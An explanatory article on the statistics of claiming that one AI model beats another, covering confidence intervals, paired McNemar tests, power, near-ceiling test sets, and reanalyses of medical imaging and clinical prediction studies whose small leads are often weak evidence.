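# Small test sets and near-ceiling score differences in claims that one AI model beats another

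## How a test score becomes a claim that one model is better

Developers compare AI models by giving them the same test, called a benchmark, and counting right answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of *items*, each of which is one question, image, task or prompt. On most benchmarks, a grader marks each answer right or wrong. A model's score is the percentage of items it answers correctly, and the *lead* is the difference between two models' scores on the same benchmark. Companies and research groups usually cite a lead as evidence when they announce that their new model is better than an older one.

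Announcements that one model beats another often report only the size of the lead. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a "highest number is best" mentality, in which authors print the top score in bold without necessarily checking whether it could be due to chance. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing language models, still describes a literature that mostly reports scores without error bars. Leaving out error bars does little harm when the lead is 20 points on several thousand items. But many claims rest on leads of one or two points, on tests of a few dozen or a few hundred items, where the best systems already answer nearly everything correctly.

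On a hypothetical 500-item test, model A answers 460 items correctly and scores 92%, while model B answers 465 correctly and scores 93%. B's 1-point lead is five items.

### A score is an estimate

Nobody chooses a model for its answers to those particular 500 items. They stand for a much larger population of similar items, and a different draw of 500 would have given somewhat different scores. The *standard error* is the typical distance between a score on a finite set of items and the score on the whole population. With right-or-wrong marking it depends only on the score $p$, written as a fraction, and the number of items $n$:

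$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error for model A is the square root of 0.92 × 0.08 / 500, or about 1.2 points. For model B it is about 1.1 points. Because the number of items, $n$, is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

A 95% *confidence interval* is usually the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives a range of 89.6% to 94.4% for A and 90.8% to 95.2% for B. The 95% means that if evaluators drew many fresh sets of items and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true score. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that misreadings of such intervals are common even among people with advanced statistical training.

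The recipe assumes that the items are a sample and that they are independent. The first assumption is reasonable for most tests but not all. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that someone who cares only about one specific set of questions, such as the published questions of a driving test, does not need to account for the sampling of items. Items that share a source can badly violate the second assumption. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that scores on 100 mathematics problems typically varied by 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and by 9.2 points when they came from ten.

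### Two models on the same items

Suppose first that A and B had been tested on different sets of 500 items. Each score would have its own standard error, and the standard error of the lead would be the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.7 points. The 95% interval for the lead is 1.0 point plus or minus 3.3, so the data are consistent with B being anywhere from 2.3 points worse than A to 4.3 points better.

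But A and B answered the same test items. Models tend to get the same items wrong, so a chance draw of easy items raises both scores, and the effect largely cancels out of the difference. A *paired comparison* uses this by comparing the models item by item. Suppose both models got 450 items right and both got 25 wrong. The remaining 25 are *discordant items*, which only one model got right. B got 15 of them and A got 10. The other 475 items provide no information about which model is better. With 25 discordant items, the standard error of B's lead is $\sqrt{25}/500$, or 1.0 point, and the interval narrows to plus or minus about 2.0 points.

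The standard test for data of this kind is McNemar's test. If the two models were equally good, each discordant item would be as likely to fall to A as to B, like a fair coin flip. The exact version of the test gives the probability that 25 fair coin flips would split 15 to 10 or more unevenly. The test is two-sided, meaning that it counts uneven splits in favour of either model. This probability, the *p-value*, is about 0.42. By convention, researchers call a lead statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05 (the two-sided 5% level), so B's lead is far from significant.

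Pairing lets a test detect smaller differences between models, and it requires only access to the item-by-item results. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) reanalysed 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many items as an unpaired one. Wang calculated that for models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, a lead must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test but only 8 in a paired one.

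Sizeable leads on small tests are often weak evidence that one system is better than another. In *PriorProof* (2026), a study of how to measure the novelty of techniques in formal proofs, a language model was compared with the paper's own measure on 76 items. The model did better on 15 and worse on 8. That is a lead of 9 percentage points, but the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.21.

### The six-item rule

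The smallest lead that can pass is six items, and only if B loses none. If B wins five items and loses none, the chance that five fair coin flips all favour B is 1 in 32. Doubling this to allow for either direction gives 0.0625, just above the 0.05 threshold. With six wins and no losses, the figure is 2 in 64, or 0.031, and the lead passes.

Losses only make matters worse. A net lead of five can come from 5–0, 6–1, 7–2 and so on, and the p-values climb from 0.0625 to 0.125 to 0.18, reaching 0.42 at 15–10. So on a single run of the test, a net lead of five items or fewer can never reach the two-sided 5% level on the exact test, however much the two models' answers overlap. Six won and none lost is the minimum, and the requirement rises quickly once B loses any items:

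| Items B loses | Items B must win | Net lead needed | In points, on 500 items | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 1.4 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 1.6 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 23 | 13 | 2.6 | 0.035 |

The rule counts items, so its size in percentage points depends on the length of the test. Six items are 1.2 points on a 500-item test and 30 points on a 20-item test. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes an experiment that compared one model with itself under different instructions, on 20 flawed engineering problems that it should have rejected. One change of instructions gained four items and lost none, a 20-point difference with a p-value of 0.12. Another gained eleven and lost none, with a p-value of about 0.001.

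The minimum of six comes from the exact test, which some statisticians think is too strict. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often several versions of the test raise a false alarm, across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact version, which should raise one at most 5% of the time, did so only 2% of the time on average, and they advise against reporting it. They prefer a variant called the mid-p test, which averaged 3.5% and never went above 5%. Under the mid-p test, winning five items and losing none is enough for significance (p = 0.031). Under the simplest approximate version, four wins and no losses are enough, but that version slightly exceeded the 5% limit in 29% of the scenarios. The minimum is therefore four, five or six items depending on the test, and a lead whose significance depends on that choice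 is fragile. The choice can also matter on large test sets. Kotawala cites two models that differ by 0.46 points on the 10,042 items of HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. The approximate test gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054.

A single run adds further uncertainty because most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer an item correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. According to *evalci*, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Evaluators can average away much of this variation by asking each item many times, but they cannot average away the variation that comes from which items are on the test. With repeated asking, an item's score becomes a fraction, so the coin-flip count no longer applies, and smaller leads become detectable. Wang estimates that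 pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable lead on HumanEval from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

### Power

A lead that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Suppose B is truly one point better, winning 3% of the whole population of items and losing 2%. A test of 500 items will then produce about 25 discordant items. With 25, B must win at least 18 for its lead to be significant under the exact test. It will win 15 on average and reach 18 only about 15% of the time.

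That percentage is the *statistical power* of the test, the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. A convenient approximation for the smallest lead a paired test can detect with 80% power is

$$2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{\text{share of items that are discordant}}{\text{number of items}}}$$

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% power. In the running example 5% of the items are discordant, and the formula gives 2.8 points. To detect a true lead of one point the test would need about 3,900 items.

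The smallest lead a test can reliably detect is larger than the smallest lead that counts as significant. With 25 discordant items, an observed lead of 2.2 points is significant, but a model with a true lead of 2.2 points would show a smaller lead about half the time. In the formula, the share of discordant items matters as much as the size of the test, so a given lead is easier to detect between two models that rarely disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies the formula to two versions of a system that answers questions about videos. Of 200 items, 18 were answered correctly only by the first version and 17 only by the second. With those 35 discordant items, the smallest lead the comparison could reliably detect was 8.3 points.

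Even a very long test can have too little statistical power to separate models with close scores. Kotawala compared each of the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of 12,032 questions across academic subjects, with the one ranked just below it. In four of the nine comparisons, the test was too short to have an 80% chance of detecting a lead of the size shown. The count rose to six when the analysis accounted for questions being grouped by subject. The order of the models in those pairs is therefore unsettled, though they may still differ in ability.

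### What changes near the ceiling

The *ceiling* of a test is the highest score it allows in practice. As scores approach the ceiling, $p(1-p)$ falls towards zero, so the standard error shrinks and small leads become, in one sense, easier to establish. But a rival can improve on the baseline model only on items that the baseline gets wrong, and very few of those remain near the ceiling.

A baseline that scores 97% on a 100-item test makes three errors. A perfect rival would win those three items and lose none, giving an exact p-value of 2 in 8, or 0.25, so no model could show a significant improvement over this baseline in a single run. Under the six-item rule, the baseline must make at least six errors for an improvement to be detectable, which requires 200 items at 97% accuracy and 600 at 99%. Equally, a 500-item test cannot show an improvement over a model that scores above 98.8%, and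 a 30-item test cannot do so above 80%. A test is *saturated* when its best models score above this limit, so that it can no longer be used to tell them apart.

These minimums are low because they assume a flawless rival. A rival that corrects half of a 97% baseline's errors and introduces no new ones, a large improvement by most standards, wins 1.5% of items. It needs 400 items for its expected number of wins to reach six, and even then its chance of winning six or more is only a little better than even. Faulty answer keys make six wins even harder to reach. If two of the baseline's six errors are on items whose official answer is wrong, a rival that answers them correctly gets no credit, leaving only four items to win.

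The usual confidence interval also breaks down here. Its recipe puts the observed score into the formula for the standard error, and at 100 out of 100 the formula returns zero. The interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if a hundred items had proved that the model never errs. An exact interval, known as Clopper–Pearson, starts instead from the question of which true scores could plausibly have produced the result. A model with a true accuracy of 96.4% answers 100 items in a row correctly about 2.5% of the time, and that is where the interval begins. A perfect score on 100 items is therefore compatible with an error on one item in 28. (A safety test in which a model never fails raises the same difficulty.)

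| Score on 100 items | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 93.7% to 100.3% | 91.5% to 99.0% | 91.5% to 99.4% |
| 100 | 100% to 100% | 96.3% to 100% | 96.4% to 100% |

For a score of 97 out of 100, the usual interval extends past 100%, and its lower end is more than two points too high. The Wilson interval, in the middle column, avoids both problems by calculating the standard error from each candidate true score rather than from the observed score.

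Statisticians have long known about this. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) called the usual interval's coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true value) chaotic, and found that the textbook rules for when the interval is safe to use are unreliable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) applied the argument to language models in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the large-sample result behind the usual interval. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100% and, for each one, simulated 200 sets of results at each of four test lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), giving 80,000 simulated tests. Then they counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy.

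On 100-item tests, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and on shorter tests they contained it even less often. Bootstrap intervals, which evaluators build by resampling the results thousands of times, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is an average over all levels of accuracy, and it is much larger near the ceiling. A model with a true accuracy of 99% gets a perfect score on 37% of 100-item tests. After a perfect score, the usual interval contains only 100% and excludes the true accuracy, so its coverage for this model cannot exceed 63%.

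For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and they consider the exact interval too wide. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the counts of right and wrong answers. For a score of 100 out of 100, its lower end is about 96.4%. For comparing two models, they recommend Bayesian intervals, preferably a paired version. The starting assumption could be criticized as arbitrary, so they tested the intervals on data generated from quite different distributions of accuracy. Some of the Bayesian intervals then came out too wide, but their coverage generally did not fall below that of the usual intervals.

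This conflicts little with Miller, who recommends the usual formula for evaluations in general. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the formula works on tests with thousands of items, but they object to using it on the short, specialised tests that evaluators increasingly rely on for the strongest models.

### Noise taken for progress, and progress missed

A small lead can mislead in two ways. The more familiar is that chance can make one model look better than another. If A and B are equally good and disagree on 25 of the 500 items, one of them will still lead by at least one percentage point 42% of the time, and a paper that prints the higher score in bold will then present that model as the new best.

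The other mistake, missing a real improvement, gets less attention because nobody announces it. If B really is one point better, the same test will miss the improvement about 85% of the time, and a developer who reads "not significant" as "no better" will throw away a real gain. When the test does find a significant improvement, the measured lead is exaggerated. With 25 discordant items, only a lead of 2.2 points or more is significant, so the published figure will be at least twice the true one. In the original example, the paired interval ran from B being one point worse to B being three points better. A developer deciding whether to replace A with B has learned from the 500 items that a large difference is unlikely, but has learned little about which model is better.

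## Medical image analysis: 347 conference papers and the probability of a false claim

Leads like the one between the two hypothetical models in the previous section are common in research on medical images. MICCAI (Medical Image Computing and Computer-Assisted Intervention), a selective conference in that field, favours papers that propose a new method and compare it with the best existing ones. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 347 papers from the 2023 conference. Where a paper gave enough information, they estimated the probability that the second-place method was really at least as good as the winner.

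The papers cover two tasks. In classification, a model assigns a whole image to a category, such as healthy or diseased. In segmentation, it marks which pixels belong to an organ or a tumour.

### What the papers reported

The conference accepted 730 papers. A search of titles and abstracts found 133 on classification and 252 on segmentation. The researchers dropped 7 classification papers and 31 segmentation papers because the task was not the paper's main subject, leaving 126 and 221. Two people independently extracted the data from each paper, and two others who had not done any extraction helped settle disagreements.

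More than 80% of the papers claimed to outperform earlier methods and printed the best scores in bold. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers ran a significance test. More than half gave no measure of uncertainty. Five papers, all on segmentation, reported how much the scores varied across an independent test set.

The median difference between the top two methods was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both classification and segmentation. For accuracy, that is one percentage point. The median test set held 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation, and the middle half of the classification test sets ranged from 98 to 4,970 images. An accuracy lead of 0.01 on 500 images is five images, but the exact McNemar test requires a lead of at least six for a significant result.

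The same group, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, had already studied the 221 segmentation papers in *Confidence intervals uncovered* and found that only one paper gave a confidence interval. They reconstructed intervals for 77 papers and got a median width of 0.03, three times the median lead. In 65% of those papers, the runner-up's score fell inside the winner's interval. This overlap is suggestive, but the comparison ignores that both models were scored on the same test cases, so it can overstate the uncertainty in the lead. The 2025 paper uses a paired calculation instead.

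### The calculation for classification

A paired comparison needs the number of discordant images, which papers rarely give. They usually report two accuracies and the size of the test set, but not the *model congruence*, which measures how far two models succeed on the same cases. For classification, it is the share of images that both models get right.

Once the congruence is known, the discordant images follow by subtraction. Write $a_w$ for the winner's accuracy, $a_r$ for the runner-up's, $c$ for the congruence and $n$ for the number of images. The numbers of images that only the winner and only the runner-up got right are

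$$x_w = n(a_w - c), \qquad x_r = n(a_r - c)$$

In the running example, the models scored 93% and 92% on 500 items and both got 450 right, so the congruence is 0.90. The formulas give 15 items that only the first model got right and 10 that only the second got right.

The next step goes from these counts to the whole population of images. Let $q_w$ be the share of the population that only the winner would get right, and $q_r$ the share that only the runner-up would. The winner is truly better if $q_w$ is larger than $q_r$. Christodoulou and colleagues start from a flat prior, which treats every possible division of the population into the four outcomes (both right, both wrong, only one or only the other right) as equally likely before the results come in. Updating on the counts gives a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over ways of dividing a whole into shares:

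$$(q_w,\ q_r,\ \text{rest}) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(x_w + 1,\ x_r + 1,\ n - x_w - x_r + 2)$$

The *probability of a false claim* is the probability, under this distribution, that $q_w \le q_r$. The researchers estimated it by drawing many random pairs of shares and counting how often the runner-up's share was at least as large as the winner's. It cannot exceed 50%, because the winner had the higher score.

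This probability exactly equals the chance of getting at least $x_w + 1$ heads in $x_w + x_r + 1$ fair coin flips. For the 15–10 split, that is the chance of at least 16 heads in 26 flips, or 16%.

This is also exactly half the two-sided p-value from the mid-p test, so with a flat prior the calculation amounts to a one-sided significance test. A p-value, however, is the probability of a lead at least this large if the new method were no better, while the Bayesian figure is the probability that the new method is no better, given the lead. Most readers want to know the Bayesian figure, but it depends on the flat prior. Someone who expects most new methods to be nearly identical to old ones would put the probability of a false claim higher.

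Congruence matters because the two accuracies fix only the size of the lead. They leave open how many discordant images the lead has to stand out against. Here are four ways in which two models could score 93% and 92% on the same 500 images:

| Both right (congruence) | Only winner right | Only runner-up right | Both wrong | Probability of a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 (0.92) | 5 | 0 | 35 | 1.6% |
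| 455 (0.91) | 10 | 5 | 30 | 11% |
| 450 (0.90) | 15 | 10 | 25 | 16% |
| 425 (0.85) | 40 | 35 | 0 | 28% |

A given lead is stronger evidence when congruence is higher. The first row shows that a 5% threshold on this probability is more lenient than the conventional two-sided test, since a lead of five images can pass. Even four wins and no losses would pass, at 3.1%.

### The Dice score and the calculation for segmentation

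Segmentation models rarely get an image simply right or wrong. The usual measure is the *Dice score*, which compares the region the model marked with the region an expert marked:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2 \times \text{area of overlap}}{\text{area marked by the model} + \text{area marked by the expert}}$$

If the model's segmentation and the reference segmentation each contain 100 pixels and share 80 of them, the Dice score is 160/200, or 0.80. A perfect match scores 1 and a complete miss scores 0. Each image gets its own score, and a paper normally reports the mean over the test set.

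There are no discordant images to count here, so congruence takes another form: the correlation between the two methods' Dice scores across images. A correlation near 1 means that the images on which one method does badly are the same ones on which the other does. With $s_w$ and $s_r$ for the spread (standard deviation) of each method's scores from image to image, and $r$ for the correlation, the standard error of the lead is

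$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_w^2 + s_r^2 - 2\,r\,s_w s_r}{n}}$$

The probability of a false claim is then the chance that a draw from Student's t distribution (close to a normal curve, with slightly heavier tails) exceeds the lead divided by this standard error. It equals the one-sided p-value of a paired t-test.

Since few papers report the spread, the group estimated it from the mean Dice score. They fitted a curve to results from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a contest with 19 methods and ten tasks, and the curve reproduced the widths of confidence intervals well in 56 other contests. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, rebuilt the calculation and found that a spread of 0.197 approximately reproduces the published segmentation results. With that spread, a correlation of 0.67 and the median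 test set of 62 images, the standard error is about 0.02. A lead of 0.01 is half the standard error, so the probability of a false claim is about 31%.

Segmentation still needs fewer images than classification for the same precision. When answers are scored as right or wrong, the scores of a model that is 80% accurate have a standard deviation of 0.4. A typical standard deviation for Dice scores is 0.2, half as large, so segmentation needs a quarter as many images. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, simulated tests based on 19 trained models for each kind of task and found that a confidence interval 0.1 wide typically takes about 50 images for segmentation and 250 for classification. They attribute the difference to the amount of information per image, which is one bit in classification and roughly one bit per pixel in segmentation.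 The true amount in segmentation is lower because neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together, but a Dice score does measure how nearly right an answer was.

### What the 86% means

The calculation requires a separate test set of known size and either accuracy or Dice scores for at least two methods. Only 43 of the 126 classification papers and 131 of the 221 segmentation papers met these conditions.

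| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the calculation | 43 | 131 |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% of papers | 53% of papers |
| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% of papers | 25% of papers |
| Test set needed to support a lead of 0.01 | at least 8 times the median of 500 | 10 times the median of 62 |

The top percentage, 86%, is the share of papers with a probability of a false claim above 5%, not the share of claims that are false. A paper at 6% counts towards it as much as one at 49%.

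The published figures give rough bounds on how many claims are false. In classification, the probability of a false claim is between 30% and the maximum of 50% for 58% of papers, between 5% and 30% for 28%, and below 5% for 14%. If these probabilities are right, averaging the lower and upper ends of the ranges across papers implies that between 19% and 38% of the classification winners were no better than the runner-up. For segmentation, the same calculation gives 9% to 23%. Most of the winners were probably at least slightly better, but a reader can't tell which ones.

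Christodoulou and colleagues go further than this when they take the 30% figures to suggest that many new methods bring no benefit. A claim with a 30% chance of being false is still 70% likely to be true. The evidence in these papers is weak, but that doesn't show that the methods don't work.

The multiples of 8 and 10 give the test set sizes at which an *observed* lead of 0.01 would bring the probability of a false claim below about 5%. Detecting a true lead of 0.01 reliably takes many more images. Sanchez and colleagues found that a value of 0.737 reproduces the classification results. If that is the runner-up's accuracy, then at a congruence of 0.67 about 14% of images are discordant. The formula for 80% power in the previous section then gives about 11,000 images, while the eightfold rule gives 4,000.

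Fewer test images are needed when scores are closer to the ceiling. If only 5% of images are discordant, as in the running example, an observed lead of 0.01 passes the 5% threshold with about 1,350 images. The pattern is similar for segmentation. In the group's fitted curve, the spread of Dice scores shrinks from about 0.20 at a mean of 0.75 to roughly 0.08 at a mean of 0.90, so two very good methods can be separated with far fewer than 620 images.

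### Borrowed congruence

The biggest weakness is that nobody knew the real congruence for any of these comparisons, so the researchers estimated it. For classification, they ran five model architectures on 12 medical imaging tasks and used the median congruence, 0.67. For segmentation, they used the median correlation among the 19 methods in the Decathlon, which was also 0.67. They repeated the analysis with the 25th and 75th percentiles (0.47 and 0.83 for classification, 0.44 and 0.82 for segmentation) and reported that their conclusions held.

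For segmentation, the conclusion is fairly robust. In the example with 62 images, moving the correlation across that range lowers the probability of a false claim from 35% to 25%, still far above 5%. Varying the estimated spread did not overturn the conclusion either.

For classification, the borrowed congruence of 0.67 can be impossible when both models score near the ceiling. Two models that score 93% and 92% must both be right on at least 85% of the images, because their errors add up to only 15%. In such cases the researchers used the nearest possible value, here 0.85. This is the last row of the table above, where the two models never misclassify the same image. That is very unlikely in practice, since models tend to get the same blurred or ambiguous scans wrong. In the running example, using 0.85 raises the probability of a false claim from 16% to 28%.

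The sensitivity analysis can't reveal this, because 0.47, 0.67 and 0.83 are all raised to 0.85 and give the same answer. The same happens with any pair of models whose accuracies average more than 91.5%. With only the median value, 0.67, the assumption of no shared errors applies to every pair averaging more than 83.5%. The 86% is therefore probably somewhat too high, by an amount that depends on how many of the 43 papers reported accuracies in that range. It may also be too high because a new method is often a modification of the one it beats, and such a pair should agree more than two unrelated architectures.

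Other biases can make the probability of a false claim higher than calculated, because the formula accounts only for the chance selection of test images. If researchers try several versions of their method on the test set and report the best, its score is inflated. The analysis included papers whose only held-out data was called a validation set, which researchers commonly use to choose between versions. If a test set includes several images from the same patient, the evidence is also weaker than the number of images suggests.

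The sample is also small. The 86% represents 37 of 43 papers, and if those papers are treated as a sample of a larger literature, the 95% Wilson interval is 73% to 93%. They all come from one year of one conference, a limitation that reanalysing the same papers can't fix. They are also methods papers, rather than the clinical studies that medical reviewers assess or the imaging contests on Kaggle. Still, a substantial majority of the classification papers would probably remain above the 5% threshold after any reasonable correction. For segmentation, "about half" is a fair description.

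Using the real item-by-item results removes the need to assume a congruence. The group has built a free online tool, Claims Reloaded, that does this. A researcher uploads a file with one row per test case and one column per method, and the tool calculates the probability of a false claim. A reviewer who has only the manuscript can enter the reported figures, but must still assume a congruence. The tool handles only accuracy and Dice scores. Its *Possible use cases* guidance mistakenly lists high model congruence among the reasons why a lead may be due to chance, when in both formulas high congruence makes a given lead more convincing.

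*False Promises* has been available as a preprint since May 2025, and Claims Reloaded's *Publication and Citation* page still cites it as one. It has had some influence on practice. For example, *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), which compares systems for detecting leukaemia, cites findings of this kind as its reason for running McNemar's test.

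### Errors that more images cannot fix

In the most direct follow-up, Sanchez and colleagues argue that the original estimates are too low. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting values of its parameters, so training the same method twice produces two models with different scores. Sanchez and colleagues added this variation to the standard error. They used a typical value of 0.01 for each method, taken from earlier studies that had retrained medical imaging models many times.

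The effect is large because a bigger test set does not reduce it. If training variation has a standard deviation of 0.01 for each method, the standard error of the lead is at least $\sqrt{0.01^2 + 0.01^2}$, or about 0.014. A claim based on a lead of 0.01 then has a 24% probability of being false, even with unlimited test images. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that a lead is convincing only if it exceeds about 0.03.

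This variation matters for a claim that one *method* is better than another, although training each method several times and averaging the results reduces it. A hospital choosing between two finished models can ignore it, because the test measures the models it would use. The value of 0.01 is uncertain. It comes from studies with 16 to 188 test cases, in which the variation ranged from 0.002 to 0.024, and Sanchez and colleagues expect the variation to be smaller on large test sets.

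These calculations all concern claims that nobody had re-tested. In *nnU-Net Revisited*, Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024) re-tested some claims by training 19 segmentation systems under common conditions on six datasets and comparing them with nnU-Net, a program from 2018 that automatically configures a standard network for each new dataset. Most of the newer methods failed to beat it. Isensee and colleagues maintain nnU-Net, so they had a stake in the result, but they also published the scores of rivals that did better.

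Small test sets were only part of the explanation. One of the six datasets, BTCV, has 30 cases, and a single method's scores varied more between parts of the data than the average scores of different methods did from each other. But BraTS, with 1,251 cases, was also poorly suited to comparing methods because it was close to saturated, with 17 of the 19 systems having mean Dice scores between 0.902 and 0.915. On KiTS, a set of 489 kidney tumour cases, the same systems ranged from 0.53 to 0.89.

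More often the original comparison had been unfair. U-Mamba's developers had credited their gains to a new kind of network layer, but they had also switched to a stronger underlying network. When Isensee and colleagues removed the new layers and kept the stronger network, the scores of one of the two U-Mamba versions changed by less than 0.003 on every dataset. A larger test set would have confirmed the original lead but would not have corrected the explanation for it.

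The larger version of MedNeXt, a more recent network, beat the original nnU-Net on all six datasets, by between 0.003 and 0.023. Such a small lead on any one dataset might have been chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for a lead on all six. Part of the advantage came from the image resolution MedNeXt used. Training it took 233 hours on a high-end processor, compared with nine hours for nnU-Net.

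## Clinical prediction, diagnosis and medical exams: what reviews and re-checks found

Systematic reviewers gather every study on a question and grade each against a fixed checklist, and for years they have examined the many published clinical models that diagnose disease or estimate a patient's risk. An early and influential review, *Artificial intelligence vs. clinicians* (Nagendran et al., 2020), looked for studies published between 2010 and June 2019 that compared deep learning with expert clinicians on medical images. It found two published randomised trials and 81 non-randomised studies. In 61 of the 81, the abstract claimed that the AI performed at least as well as clinicians. Only nine were prospective, meaning that the researchers planned the study before collecting the cases, and six took place in a real clinical setting. The reviewers rated 58 of the 81 at high risk of bias.

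The median number of experts in the comparison group was four. A claim about "clinicians" based on four people generalizes from them to a profession, so the number of experts limits the evidence just as the number of images does. Testing the same four on another thousand images would measure their performance more precisely, but would reveal little about how other clinicians perform.

Two recent reviews also rated most studies at high risk of bias. *Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis and prognosis of leprosy, leishmaniasis, and schistosomiasis* (Franco, Souza and colleagues, 2026) gave that rating to 62 of 69 studies and found no trend between 2015 and 2025. *Applications of Machine Learning for Early Diagnosis and Prognosis* (Van de Putte and Speeckaert, 2026) gave it to 49 of 57 studies on chronic kidney disease.

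Both reviews used versions of PROBAST, a checklist that covers a study's participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. A study at high risk of bias in any one of these domains is rated high risk overall, so the overall rating doesn't show what went wrong. One model's lead over another can be doubtful for three different reasons: the test had too few cases, nobody tested whether the difference exceeded chance, or the test data were too similar to the training data. A larger test set fixes only the first problem. The second requires a statistical test, and the third requires test data from a different source.

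### AUC

Accuracy is a poor measure when a disease is rare. If 1% of patients develop a blood clot, a model that predicts "no clot" for everyone is 99% accurate. Clinical studies therefore often report the *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half.

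Suppose a model gives two sick patients scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. It scores the sick patient higher in five of the six sick–healthy pairs, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1. Some studies call the AUC the c-statistic.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A model that predicted double every patient's true risk would have the same AUC as one that predicted the true risks, but a doctor who used it to decide on treatment would treat too many people. Calibration is how well predicted risks match observed rates. *Artificial intelligence for venous thromboembolism risk stratification in surgical patients* (Shah, Gadelrab and colleagues, 2026), a review of models that predict blood clots after surgery, found that only 12 of 34 studies reported calibration. This was the main reason the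 review rated 31 of the 34 at high risk of bias.

### Too few cases

The uncertainty of an AUC depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, whether that is the patients with the condition or those without it, so the total number of patients can be misleading. A study by Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023), which Shah and colleagues reviewed, covered 1,600 patients who had hernia surgery, about 1% of whom developed clots. At that rate, about three of the 320 patients in the test set would have had clots.

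The best AI model had an AUC of 0.74, against 0.67 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The AUC here is the share of clot-free patients whom the model ranked below a clot patient, averaged over the three clot patients. Moving one of those three up past 21% of the clot-free patients would produce the whole lead of 0.07. The model was also the best of eight that the researchers compared with logistic regression.

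When scores are near the ceiling, a lead can again depend on one patient. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) predicted clots in patients with digestive tumours, and reported an AUC of 1.000 for their AI model and 0.992 for logistic regression. The test set had 259 patients. If 18% had clots, as in the full group, about 47 had clots and 212 did not, which makes 9,964 pairs of one patient with a clot and one without. An AUC of 0.992 means logistic regression ranked about 80 of those pairs in the wrong order. One patient with a clot, ranked below 80 of the 212 patients without, would account for all of them.

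Researchers could avoid such tests by calculating beforehand how many cases they need, but few report doing so. Fanelli, Tisci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, reviewed ten studies of AI for detecting bone loss around dental implants on X-rays, and only one justified its sample size. The groups of clinicians used for comparison are also still small. Van de Putte and Speeckaert include a model for predicting dangerously high potassium that outscored just two nephrologists (kidney specialists).

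### Leads that nobody tested

Van de Putte and Speeckaert list eight head-to-head comparisons of a machine-learning model with either an established clinical tool or clinicians. They describe the model as better in five, comparable in one and worse in two. Only three of the eight comparisons had a formal statistical test.

Those three comparisons show that the size of a lead is not enough to tell whether it is statistically significant. Tian and colleagues' model for detecting kidney disease on ultrasound had an AUC of 0.918, against 0.869 for senior physicians, a significant difference of 0.049 (p < 0.001). Qin and colleagues' model for predicting kidney scarring had a larger lead over a clinical model, 0.86 to 0.80, but it was not significant. The third model, which predicts kidney failure within six months, beat a widely used risk equation by 0.149 (p = 0.0013).

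A lead that was not tested for statistical significance may still be real. One of the five "superior" models classified the stage of kidney disease from biopsy images with 65% accuracy, compared with 35% for a method based on a pathologist's scores. Chance would be unlikely to explain a 30-point lead even on 50 images, so the missing test matters much less here than it would for a small lead.

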